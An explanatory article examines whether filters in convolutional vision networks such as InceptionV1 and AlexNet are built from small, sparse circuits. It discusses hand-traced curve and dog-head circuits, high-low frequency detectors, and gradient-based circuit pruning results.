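# Are the filters of convolutional vision networks built from small, sparse circuits?

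## What does it mean to say that a filter is built from a small circuit?

A convolutional neural network takes in an image as grids of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids from the previous ones. Training on examples sets the numbers that govern each step. From about 2012 these networks became the standard tool for recognising objects in photographs, and several of the best known are still common subjects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Each unit in a network depends, directly or indirectly, on hundreds or thousands of connections. The circuits view, one position in that field, holds that a small and understandable subset of these connections accounts for most of what the unit does.

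### How a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids, one each for the red, green and blue intensity at every pixel. Each grid is a channel. A convolutional layer turns one stack of channels into another by means of kernels, which are small grids of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. A kernel slides across a single input channel. At every position it multiplies each of its weights by the number underneath and adds up the products, and the sum becomes one entry in a new grid. (The documentation of PyTorch's *Conv2d*, a standard software implementation, calls this operation cross-correlation, since convolution in the strict sense flips the kernel first. For learned weights the difference has no consequence.)

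A 3 by 3 kernel with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right responds to vertical edges. Over a uniform patch of image, the products cancel and the sum is 0. If the patch has 0s in the left column and 1s in the other two, the sum is 3. If it has 1s in the left and middle columns and 0s in the right, the sum is −3. The new grid is therefore high where the image changes from dark to light across a vertical edge, going from left to right, and low where it changes from light to dark.

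One kernel reads one channel, but a layer usually has many channels coming in. A filter is a full set of kernels, one per input channel, together with a single constant called the bias. The layer adds up the grids from all the filter's kernels, position by position, adds the bias, and so obtains one output channel. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, set this out in a formula which, with lighter notation, reads:

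$$Z_j = b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{C} W_{j,k} * A_k$$

Here $A_k$ is the $k$-th of the $C$ input channels, $W_{j,k}$ is the kernel that links it to output channel $j$, the star is the sliding operation, and $b_j$ is the bias. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative entry of $Z_j$ with zero, and the result is one of the next layer's input channels. Some papers use "kernel" and "filter" interchangeably, but the difference matters here because a kernel is a connection and a filter is one of the things it connects.

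The ReLU also makes it harder to say how much a connection contributes, because its effect on the output depends on the image. Before the ReLU, each input channel adds or subtracts its own amount, which can be read off separately. Suppose one connection subtracts 5. If the other terms sum to 20 on one image, the connection lowers the output from 20 to 15. If they sum to −3 on another, the output is zero with or without it.

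Now count the connections behind a single filter. Let the image have 3 channels, the first layer produce 16 and the second 32, and pick one filter in the third layer. It reads 32 channels and so has 32 kernels of its own. Each of those 32 channels comes from a second-layer filter with 16 kernels, and each of the 16 first-layer channels comes from a filter with 3. The total is

$$32 + 32 \times 16 + 16 \times 3 = 592.$$

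With 3 by 3 kernels, that makes 5,328 weights in a toy example, not counting biases. Hamblin and colleagues count 12,864 kernels preceding one filter in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, a real network.

### Features, circuits and the share kept

Much of the vocabulary for describing parts of this wiring comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from researchers at OpenAI. It defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which in a network means a direction, or weighted combination of the units in one layer. The simplest direction is a single filter. (A filter returns a grid rather than one number, so in practice researchers have to summarize it, for example by taking the sum of the grid's absolute values or its highest entry.) *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word more narrowly,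 for a structure whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. The older definition is more useful for asking whether filters mean anything because, unlike the newer one, it doesn't require a feature to mean something.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of some of its features and the weighted connections between them. In a convolutional network, the connection between two filters in adjacent layers is a kernel. A circuit for the third-layer filter above consists of a few of the 592 kernels that have a path forward to it, with the rest set to zero. A circuit that keeps 10% of them has about 59 kernels. These might be 4 kernels feeding the filter itself, 7 feeding each of the 4 second-layer filters that those kernels come from, and all 3 feeding each of the 9 first-layer filters that the second-layer filters draw on (4 + 28 + 27 = 59). Hamblin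 and colleagues search for such subsets automatically, which they call circuit pruning, and do not let the remaining weights change afterwards. With retraining, one could build a small network that imitates the filter, but its existence would prove little about the original.

The share kept is the number of components in the circuit divided by the number of relevant components, here 59 out of 592, or 10%. The figure depends heavily on the denominator. If the third layer has 64 filters, the three layers together hold 48 + 512 + 2,048 = 2,608 kernels, and the same circuit is 2.3% of them. A single share can also average over large differences between layers. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) reports AlexNet circuits for whole object categories that need 6% of the network but keep about 93% of the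 weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth.

The word "sparsity" has two opposite meanings. Hamblin and colleagues call a circuit ".1 sparse" if it contains 10% of the relevant kernels. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, in *SNIP* (2018), define sparsity as the percentage of parameters removed, so a network with 10% left is 90% sparse. Hamblin and colleagues use the opposite meaning even though one of the scoring rules they test is adapted from SNIP's. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, report an average circuit sparsity of 45.3% but do not define the term. They describe pruning as a sweep over "increasing circuit sparsities", which suggests that 45.3% is the share removed and 54.7% the share kept.

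Other terms are also used inconsistently. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020) finds that "Pruned%" means the fraction remaining in some papers and the fraction removed in others, and that "compression ratio" is used both for original size divided by compressed size and for one minus the inverse of that. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) uses "compression ratio" in a third way, for the fraction preserved. A network with a tenth of its weights left therefore has a compression ratio of 10, 90% or 10%, depending on the definition. The survey's glossary also defines "sparsity ratio" as the portion of zero weights and then equates it with the fraction preserved, which is correct only when exactly half the weights are zero. Converting every figure to the share of weights kept removes the ambiguity where the source gives enough detail to do so.

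### The networks in question

Most of the examples come from four families of network, in versions trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted for this purpose into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, from 2012, is the oldest and simplest. It has five convolutional layers in a row, then three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. InceptionV1, from 2014, splits its layers into parallel branches with kernels of different sizes and joins their outputs. It has around 10,000 neurons according to Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, which is few enough for a group of people to go through one by one. VGG, also from 2014, is a plain chain like AlexNet but deeper, with 3 by 3 kernels throughout. The number in names such as VGG11 and VGG19 is the number of layers that have weights. ResNet, from 2015, adds the input of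 each block of layers to the block's output, and these shortcuts made it practical to train much deeper networks.

The counting rule above applies directly to AlexNet and VGG. In InceptionV1, many connections pass through a narrow intermediate layer of 1 by 1 kernels. Olah and colleagues multiply the two steps into a single set of weights and acknowledge that this ignores one ReLU. In a ResNet, some paths run along the shortcuts and skip kernels. "Ten per cent of the connections" therefore does not mean quite the same thing across architectures.

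### The claims in *Zoom In*, and four claims to keep apart

The present debate starts from three claims that Olah and colleagues made about neural networks. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, correspond to directions, and can be rigorously studied and understood. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be rigorously studied and understood. The third, which they called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They described the claims as speculative and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the other, about how cells form, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues drew their evidence mostly from InceptionV1, where they had traced cases such as a family of curve detectors.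 Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that a couple of low-level features recurred in several architectures.

None of these claims mentions a percentage. The essay remarks that the circuits under study often have fewer than a dozen features but can be much larger, and it concedes a long tail of smaller connections to the curve detectors. The quantitative hypothesis came two years later with Hamblin and colleagues, who proposed that a trained network contains, for a given feature $f$, a sparse path of computation $\hat{f}$ such that $\hat{f}(x) \approx f(x)$. Put the essay and the hypothesis together and there are four separate things that "filters are built from small circuits" might mean:

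1. A few of the connections behind a filter are enough to approximate its response.
2. A person can understand what those few connections compute.
3. The circuits of all the features, taken together, explain the network.
4. The same holds in other networks.

Even the bare claim about approximation could easily fail. If the 32 inputs to the toy filter vary independently and equally across images, a circuit that keeps three of them will correlate with the full sum at only about 0.31 (the square root of 3/32), before any ReLU. If those three have ten times the standard deviation of the other 29, the correlation is about 0.95. Whether training produces filters with such uneven inputs is an empirical question.

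Few connections need not be understandable ones. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues suspect that such mixtures arise from superposition, the spreading of a feature over several units that also do other work. If a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, they point out, the one connection amounts to 25 that nobody can consider individually. A circuit with just four such kernels leading into its filter would hide a hundred. There is also some evidence, from a different architecture, that thinning out weights does not by itself make a computation simpler. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned vision transformers, which process images mainly by attention rather than convolution, and extracted the circuit behind the decision for each of 100 image classes. With 70% and 90% of the weights gone,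 the circuits held about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those of the unpruned model, but no fewer nodes, and the nodes are what a reader has to interpret. (Node count is only a proxy for difficulty, of course.)

Even if every filter has a small, perfectly clear circuit, the network may still be unexplained. Suppose filters A and B both respond mainly to fur, and later layers tell wolves from huskies by the difference between them. On some photograph, A gives 80.5 and B gives 79.5. Each filter's small circuit computes the fur signal, 80, and omits many weak kernels that together add half a point to A and subtract half a point from B. Over a varied set of images, with fur signals from 0 to 100, each circuit tracks its filter almost perfectly. But on this photograph the difference between A and B is 1 in the network and 0 in the circuits, so the circuits don't explain how the network tells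 a wolf from a husky.

Small circuits can also overlap. If all 64 filters in the toy network's third layer had circuits of the shape described earlier, each circuit would use 55 of the 560 kernels in the first two layers. The average kernel would then belong to about six circuits, possibly with a different role in each. Andrade and Konkle compared AlexNet's category circuits in pairs and found that some categories had clearly distinct circuits, while most shared much of their wiring.

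Saying that "the same holds" for other networks can mean that they too have small, readable circuits, or that they have the same circuits, which is what universality asserts. The first can easily be true without the second. For example, one network might detect circles by assembling four arcs, and another by comparing the brightness of a centre with that of the ring around it. Both circuits are simple, but a complete description of one would not describe the other. Researchers have debated a case of this kind in small networks that are not image models but are trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) discusses earlier results in which different models seemed to learn quite different circuits for this task, and answers them with evidence that the models' representations share the same geometry.

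Olah and colleagues thought circuits would still be worth studying if universality failed. But researchers could not then build a catalogue of visual features, like a periodic table, that carries over from model to model. They would have to concentrate on a handful of important networks and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year".

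## What do the circuits traced by hand in InceptionV1 show?

From 2018 onwards, a small group at OpenAI went through InceptionV1 filter by filter, working out what each one responded to and which earlier filters fed into it. (The group usually called filters "neurons".) *Zoom In* introduced the project, and longer articles on particular circuits followed. The most thorough of these concern ten filters that respond to curves. The group chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and the filters are only a few layers deep, so it is possible, with patience, to trace every path back to the pixels.

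### What the curve detectors respond to

The ten filters belong to mixed3b, the last of the five layers that the group called early vision (the other four are conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2 and mixed3a). According to Olah and colleagues, each filter responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, in its own range of orientations. Together the ranges cover the full circle, with some gaps. The response is a little higher if the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or if short lines run perpendicular to it. Filters for circles, spirals or S-shapes don't count as curve detectors, because a curve is only part of the shape they detect.

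The group studied one of the ten curve detectors especially closely. It fires in about 11% of cases across ImageNet, usually weakly, but a plain drawing of an arc can push a curve detector as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. Among photographs, clean curves in the right orientation give the highest values, and curves that are too flat or slightly turned give lower ones. Before the ReLU, straight lines tend to give values near zero, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees give the most negative values. Barely visible changes to a drawn arc can shift the response by several standard deviations.

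One member of the group then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the filter's responses. The group estimated that images he labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the filter's total activation. They attributed the other 45%, from images in which he had seen no suitable curve, to labelling errors and noise, because faint curves appeared when they visualised the earlier features behind these responses. But those earlier features are mostly curve and line detectors themselves, which weakens this defence, since the visualisations would tend to contain curves whatever was in the photograph.

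### From edges to curves

InceptionV1 builds curve detectors in several stages, according to *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024), which takes its account from the group's own summary. The first stage consists of Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. These combine into rough "proto-lines", then into lines and early curves, and finally into the curve detectors of mixed3b. The stages work in much the same way, with a later filter having positive weights for an earlier one at the positions where the smaller shape would lie along the larger one.

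The last stage shows this most clearly. The weights that link an early curve detector in mixed3a to a full one in mixed3b form a 5 by 5 grid. If the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights trace a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. In an example with invented numbers, five weights along the curve are 2 and the other twenty are −0.25. A matching curve makes the early detector fire with strength 1 at the five positions along it, for a total of 10. A texture of many small curves makes it fire with strength 1 at all 25 positions, for a total of 10 − 5 = 5. The small negative weights thus help to separate one long curve from a repeating pattern.

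If an early curve detector and a later one have opposing orientations, the weights between them are negative along the curve, so the early detector lowers the later one's response. If their orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that fits better. The pattern of weights rotates as the preferred orientation changes from one curve detector to the next. Olah and colleagues call a circuit with this kind of symmetry equivariant. Someone who understands the weights behind one curve detector therefore understands most of what there is to know about the other nine.

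### Seven arguments that they detect curves

*Zoom In* offers seven arguments that these filters are curve detectors. Four rely only on how the filters respond to images, and the other three involve the connections between filters.

| Argument | What the researchers did | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimised an image to make the filter respond strongly, and got curves | Behaviour |
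| Dataset examples | Looked at the ImageNet images with strong and moderate responses | Behaviour |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves of many orientations, curvatures and backgrounds | Behaviour |
| Joint tuning | Rotated an image until one detector stopped firing and the next began | Behaviour of the family |
| Implementation | Read a curve-detecting algorithm off the incoming weights | Mechanism |
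| Use | Checked which later filters draw on the curve detectors, and how | Mechanism, downstream |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of a new network by hand to detect curves | Mechanism |

The behavioural arguments are good evidence that each curve detector represents a meaningful feature. They don't show whether a small circuit produces the detector, because they would hold equally well if it depended on thousands of tiny connections that nobody could follow.

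Reading the incoming weights helps answer that question but relies heavily on judgement, because the researcher has to recognise an arc in a grid of numbers and decide that the other numbers matter less. In the next layers, filters for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors in the expected way. This makes it less likely that the match with curves is an accident of the test images, but it doesn't help explain how the curve detectors themselves work. Only the handwritten circuit tests the explanation in a way that could visibly fail.

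Olah and colleagues ruled out a second kind of image that makes the filters fire both often and strongly, but not one that makes them fire only rarely or weakly.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) reported the reconstruction in *Curve Circuits*. According to Rabiza, they first sorted the filters in the early layers into families, then traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input and drew a schematic of how each family feeds the next. They used this understanding to set the weights of a blank network. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls the result a "clean room" reimplementation, a software engineering term for rewriting a program without copying its code. A small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of filters over five layers, without any training.

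The researchers then showed the same synthetic curves to both networks. The artificial curve detectors approximated InceptionV1's across a range of radii and orientations. Their main shortfall was that they were not robust to changes in colour and texture, which have little effect on how InceptionV1's detectors respond to curves.

Rabiza concludes that the researchers had decomposed this part of InceptionV1 correctly, which is reasonable for curves on plain backgrounds. The design came from InceptionV1's own families of filters, so it would be odd if it worked for unrelated reasons, although matching outputs can't prove that the mechanisms match. The failure on colour and texture, however, suggests that the schematic leaves out something important. *Curve Circuits* reports that shape filters in the natural network incorporate increasingly sophisticated texture and colour filters from layer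 to layer, and some of the missing robustness may come from those connections.

A circuit can be small because it has few parameters or because its description is short. The handmade network is small only in the second sense. It has around 50,000 parameters, which is a lot for ten filters, but most families consist of rotated copies of one pattern, and this symmetry cuts the amount that a person has to understand about fiftyfold. A researcher can explain 50,000 parameters with a page of rules even if every parameter is necessary. So the experiment strongly supports the claim that a person can understand a circuit, but offers much weaker support for the claim that a few connections are enough. It gives no figure for the share of connections kept, because Cammarata and colleagues wrote new weights instead of deleting old ones.

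### Dog heads and cars

The wiring can also be orderly for objects more complex than curves. ImageNet has around a hundred breeds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many filters for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers. Across three of those layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, which sharpens the difference between them. They then meet in filters that respond to a head facing either way.

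The spatial details fit this account. Filters for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. The filters that combine left-facing and right-facing heads are excited by each in a separate region. These regions extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts can converge on the same point.

The network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which would also have worked on many photographs. The researchers were surprised that training produced two separate pathways instead. This makes the example more valuable, because the weights ruled out a simpler explanation that the images alone might not have ruled out. Olah and colleagues also mention more direct routes by which parts of heads influence the later detectors, bypassing both pathways, but they give no figure for how much of the response travels that way.

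In a later layer, mixed4c, they found a filter that responds to cars. It has positive weights for wheels at the bottom of its field of view and for car windows at the top. The next layer then spreads the car feature over several filters that mostly respond to dogs. The car circuit is easy to understand, but only because it leaves the wheel and window detectors unexplained. Hamblin and colleagues point out that such a diagram moves the question of how the network detects a car back by one layer. They add that extending it towards the pixels would be useful, but that the diagram could become massive and unreadable unless it left out a great deal. The group that found the car filter did trace the curve detectors back to the image, through five layers. A car detector in mixed4c lies several layers further from the image, and its circuit would have to include the circuits of the wheel and window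 detectors.

### High-low frequency detectors

A person could have guessed all of these examples, since anyone designing a vision system would include curves, heads and wheels. The researchers may therefore have seen what they expected to see. The high-low frequency detectors are the best answer to this worry, because the group had not expected to find anything like them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen filters in mixed3a that respond when one side of their receptive field has fine detail and the other side is smooth. In photographs, this contrast often marks the edge of an object in focus against a blurred background, such as the head feathers of a hummingbird.

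Judging by its weights, such a filter seems to get its orientation entirely from how it arranges two kinds of unoriented texture detector in space, rather than from detectors that already have an orientation. For every detector examined, the strongest inputs from conv2d2 fall into the same two clusters, one for textures with fine detail and one for smooth textures. The fine-detail cluster excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the smooth cluster does the reverse.

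To check that the clusters were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers by adding together a few patterns. They applied it to the incoming weights and got one weighted group of filters for high frequencies and another for low. They then tested both groups on synthetic patterns and found that each group's response depended on the pattern's frequency and hardly at all on its orientation, as the account requires.

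The later connections make sense too. Of the 20 filters in mixed3b with the largest overall weights from the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. Many of them respond about the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which suits a filter that detects edges between two objects.

Some of the weights do not fit the two-part summary. One contributing filter in conv2d2 responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has a spatial structure. If the detector it feeds used that structure, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they don't. The filter seems to contribute simply as another detector of fine detail, and the article can only suggest why. The summary is therefore a good approximation, but it leaves out known exceptions.

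### From chosen examples to filters in general

Beyond these cases, the group tried to survey early vision as a whole by sorting the 1,056 filters of the first five layers into families. This is easy in the first layer, where 85% of the filters detect either lines or contrasting colours, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. By mixed3b, many filters can no longer be described simply in terms of lines and colours but don't yet correspond to a recognisable object. The group regarded some of its families as probably real and many others as convenient groupings. It spent months studying some filters and only a few minutes on others.

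Olah said in his talk that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 filters quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If coverage means the same standard of understanding, about 850 of the 3,000 are in early vision, and the other 2,150 are about one in four of the nearly 9,000 later filters. The traced circuits are disproportionately in the part of the network that people understand best. Naming a filter is also much easier than tracing its circuit, and the group named thousands of filters but published detailed circuits for only a few families.

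Selection affects the connections as well as the filters, because a hand-drawn circuit shows the strongest weights and omits the many smaller ones. Olah and colleagues don't understand the role of many of these smaller weights in the curve detectors, but they regard the large weights as "the primary story". Whether that is right depends on how the small weights act together. In a hypothetical filter with 10 incoming weights of 1 and 240 of 0.1, the large weights account for about 81% of the variance in the sum if all the inputs vary independently and equally, so it seems fair to call them the main story. But on an image where all the inputs are active at strength 1, the large weights contribute 10 and the small ones 24. Which case is typical can't be determined from the weights alone, because it depends on how often the small inputs are active at the same time and whether they raise or lower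 the sum.

The 5 by 5 grids raise a more technical problem, because they are multiplied-out weights that combine a narrow layer of 1 by 1 kernels with the layer after it:

$$W_{j,i} = \sum_k V_{j,k}\,U_{k,i}$$

Here $U_{k,i}$ is the weight from early feature $i$ to channel $k$ of the narrow layer, and $V_{j,k}$ is the 5 by 5 kernel from that channel to curve detector $j$. Multiplying the weights leaves out the ReLU, which can matter a great deal for inhibition. For example, a channel might have a weight of 1 from an early curve detector in the right orientation and −1 from one in the opposing orientation, and the later curve detector might have a weight of 2 from that channel. If we ignore biases and positions, the multiplied weights are 2 and −2. If only the opposing detector fires, with strength 3, these weights give a contribution of −6. In the actual network, the channel's sum is −3,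 the ReLU turns it into 0, and the channel contributes nothing.

So the multiplied-out weights could suggest inhibition that the network doesn't carry out. This is unlikely for the curve detector studied most closely, because curves turned well away from its preferred orientation drive it far below zero before its own ReLU. When researchers know a circuit only from its weights, they don't have this independent behavioural check. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* goes further and drops the ReLUs when it connects layers that are not adjacent. It calls this "not a great approximation", useful mainly for a rough sense of influence.

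More recent work also casts doubt on whether a single filter is the right thing to explain. The ten curve detectors leave gaps between their orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions out of many. Some directions matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that both the filters and these extra directions are fragments of one continuous structure. They trained a similar model that uses groups of directions, and a single group stayed active for curves of every orientation.

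To see how that group encodes orientation, they swept a synthetic curve through a full turn and split the group's activity into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per turn. The first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% together. It is easy to see how a curve detector could come out of such a code. Give each wave an amplitude equal to the square root of its share and line up the peaks:

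$$r(\theta) = 0.77\cos\theta + 0.42\cos 2\theta + 0.35\cos 3\theta$$

At the preferred orientation this gives 1.54. At 45 degrees away it gives 0.30, at 90 degrees −0.42 and at 180 degrees −0.70. After a ReLU, that is a filter which responds only to curves near one orientation. (This is an illustration, since real filters need not weight the waves in this way.)

The findings of Fel and colleagues don't refute the curve circuit. The ten filters still exist, each with its own incoming weights, and the analysis examined the filters' activity rather than the connections between them. But if Fel and colleagues are right, the circuit of one curve detector explains only part of a larger structure, and the handmade network succeeded partly because it rebuilt the whole family of detectors together.

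### Predicting the effect of an edit

Olah and colleagues answered the charge that reading circuits by eye is unscientific by arguing that claims about circuits are falsifiable. They argued that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. For a small enough circuit, the prediction can be worked out mathematically, but each claim covers only a tiny part of the network.

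This is a good standard, but few such edits have been published. *Zoom In* promised that a future article would test its account of the dog-head circuit by editing the weights. Olah reports one such edit in his talk. The group removed the right-facing detector for a head with a neck, and the network then misclassified animals facing right. He gives no error rate. The group also suggested that editing might remove the curve detectors' response to perpendicular lines. The handmade curve detectors remain the most ambitious test, although they replaced the learned weights entirely instead of changing a few and predicting the result.

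Removing a detector shows that the network needs it, but gives little evidence about whether the detector works as described. The network would get worse at recognizing right-facing animals whichever of the detector's weights produced its response. A stricter test would keep the detector and mirror the weights that respond to a head on one side of the neck. If the account is correct, the detector should then respond to heads on the other side.

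## How much of the network does a single filter need?

People who trace circuits by hand choose which connections to draw, and they rarely measure how much of the filter's response remains without the others. Hamblin and colleagues automated the choice with a method that deletes most of the kernels behind a chosen filter, runs the rest on photographs, and compares the filter's output with the original. They studied AlexNet in the most detail and also ran the method on VGG11, Inception and ResNet18.

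### Deleting kernels without retraining

Suppose $m$ parameters lie on some path to the filter. Write $\theta$ for their trained values, $\bar\theta$ for the values after pruning, and $f(\theta; x_i)$ for the filter's response to image $x_i$. The task is then to find

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\bigr| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\bar\theta\|_0\le\kappa,\quad \bar\theta_j\in\{\theta_j,0\}.$$

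The sum measures how far the filter's responses move over $n$ images. The first condition allows at most $\kappa$ non-zero parameters. The second rules out retraining by requiring every parameter to either keep its trained value or become zero. Engineers who prune a network to reduce the resources it needs usually alternate between deleting parameters and training the rest to compensate.

A "parameter" in this formula can be a single weight, a kernel or a whole filter. Engineers tend to remove whole filters, since standard linear algebra software runs a smaller dense network efficiently. Hamblin and colleagues remove kernels because each kernel is one line in a circuit diagram. Removing individual weights could make a circuit look sparse without simplifying its diagram. If every 3 by 3 kernel kept one of its nine weights, the circuit would still have all of its connections with only 11% of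 the weights.

Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about $4\times10^{43}$ ways to choose 13 kernels out of 12,864. Even deleting the kernels one at a time and checking the effect on 2,000 images would take nearly 26 million runs of the network. Hamblin and colleagues therefore give each kernel a saliency score, an estimate of how much the filter's response would change without it, and keep the $\kappa$ kernels with the highest scores. This selection is easy to make, but its quality depends on how accurate the scores are.

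### Scoring a kernel

The scores rely on gradients. The gradient of $f$ with respect to some number inside the network is the rate at which $f$ changes as that number changes, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all the kernels at once. If a kernel produces the value $a$ at some position, a first-order Taylor approximation predicts the response with that value set to zero:

$$f(a=0)\approx f(a)-a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

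So the estimated change is the value times its gradient. ActGrad takes the size of this product at each position in the kernel's output grid, which has height $H$ and width $W$, and averages over the grid:

$$S_{\text{ActGrad}}=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|.$$

SNIP applies the same idea to the weights of the kernel, whose height and width are $K_h$ and $K_w$:

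$$S_{\text{SNIP}}=\frac{1}{K_hK_w}\sum_{h,w}\left|w_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{h,w}}\right|.$$

Take an invented kernel with a single weight of 2, which slides over four positions.

| Position | Input | Kernel's output | Gradient of $f$ | Output × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At position 2 the filter is very sensitive, but the kernel contributes nothing there. At position 4 the kernel is active, but later layers block its effect. The ActGrad score is (2 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. For SNIP, the gradient with respect to the weight is the sum of each input times its gradient, or 1 + 0 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. Multiplying this by the weight gives a score of 1. At position 3 the kernel lowers the response, which in SNIP partly cancels the increase at position 1, whereas ActGrad counts both toward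 the kernel's importance.

Hamblin and colleagues score a kernel for a set of images by adding up its scores on the individual images. They take the gradient of the sum of the absolute values in the filter's output grid.

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can miss the effect of deleting a whole kernel when a ReLU is involved. Say an intermediate filter receives −5 from one kernel and a total of 3 from the others. The sum is −2, so the ReLU outputs 0 and passes back a gradient of 0. Both rules therefore give the inhibiting kernel a score of 0 on this image, although deleting it would raise the filter's output from 0 to 3. Adding scores over many images helps only if the kernel also has some influence in images where the filter stays active.

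Both rules also judge each kernel in the intact network, while the circuit will lack most of the other kernels. FORCE, a variant of SNIP, tries to correct for this by pruning in stages and recomputing the scores after each one. Hamblin and colleagues use ten stages, with the number of kernels left after stage $t$ given by

$$k_t=\exp\bigl(\alpha\log k+(1-\alpha)\log m\bigr),\qquad \alpha=t/10,$$

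where $m$ is the starting number and $k$ the final one. Going from 12,864 kernels to 13 means removing about half of them at each stage: 6,454 remain after the first, 3,238 after the second, and so on. The drawback is that each stage estimates the change from the previous, already damaged circuit, so the errors can accumulate.

One baseline deletes kernels at random. The other scores each kernel by the average magnitude of its weights and gives zero to any kernel with no path to the filter. This score can mislead because a kernel's influence also depends on the connections after it. A kernel with a weight of 5 that reaches the filter only through a weight of 0.01 has a combined weight of 0.05, but the magnitude score would still rank it near the top.

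### The results for AlexNet

Hamblin and colleagues first compared the scoring rules on 60 randomly chosen filters per network, spread evenly from the third convolutional layer to the last. They left out the first two layers to get circuits with several stages. For each filter, they scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each category, and extracted circuits at 13 sizes, from 99% of the relevant kernels down to 0.1%. They calculated the Pearson correlation between each circuit's responses and the filter's, ignoring its sign. A value of 1 means the two sets of responses have an exact linear relationship.

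ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead at some sizes, so FORCE's repeated scoring brought little benefit. All three beat the magnitude baseline, which suggests that many kernels with large weights serve the network's overall task but matter little to any particular filter. This is what one would expect if different filters depend on different parts of the network.

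The team then used ActGrad on all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. With half of the relevant kernels left, every filter kept a correlation above 0.99 in a version of AlexNet that the researchers trained further to make it sparse. Below about 20%, the filters diverged more and more. Some deteriorated quickly, while a few still had well-preserved responses at 0.1%, the smallest size tested.

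The extra training makes the first of these results much less surprising. It lasted 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and added a penalty on the weights. For each input channel, the main part of the penalty takes the square root of each kernel's total absolute weight, adds up the roots and squares the sum. Two kernels with a total weight of 4 each give a penalty of (2 + 2)² = 16, while one kernel with a weight of 8 and another with none give only 8. The penalty therefore favors concentrating the weights in fewer kernels. The extra training lowered the network's accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%.

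After this training, the share of kernels with an average weight above 0.001 was 100% in the first layer, 82% in the second, and 54%, 63% and 58% in the last three. The five layers of the common PyTorch version of AlexNet have 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 filters, so computing the output of one fifth-layer filter involves about 185,000 kernels. About 61% of those have an average weight above 0.001. If the other 39% still count as relevant, as the paper's definition implies, a circuit with half the relevant kernels can keep about 82% of the kernels above that threshold. A correlation above 0.99 is then roughly what one should expect, so it is weak evidence that filters depend on few connections.

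Hamblin and colleagues plot the ordinary AlexNet next to the sparse version but give no figures for the ordinary one in the text. The claim that every filter survives the loss of half its kernels therefore applies only to the network whose training encouraged sparsity. They also compare scoring rules on the ordinary network, and gradient scores beat magnitude there too.

At the smallest sizes, ranking kernels by score can produce circuits whose kernels don't connect to each other. The ranking may keep a kernel in the third layer but delete everything that feeds it, and sometimes no complete path from the image to the filter remains. In the sparse AlexNet this happened to 5.7% of circuits at a share of 1%, to 29.8% at 0.5%, and to 80.7% at 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues give such circuits a correlation of 0. If the last rate holds for all 896 filters, only about 170 had a connected circuit at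 0.1%.

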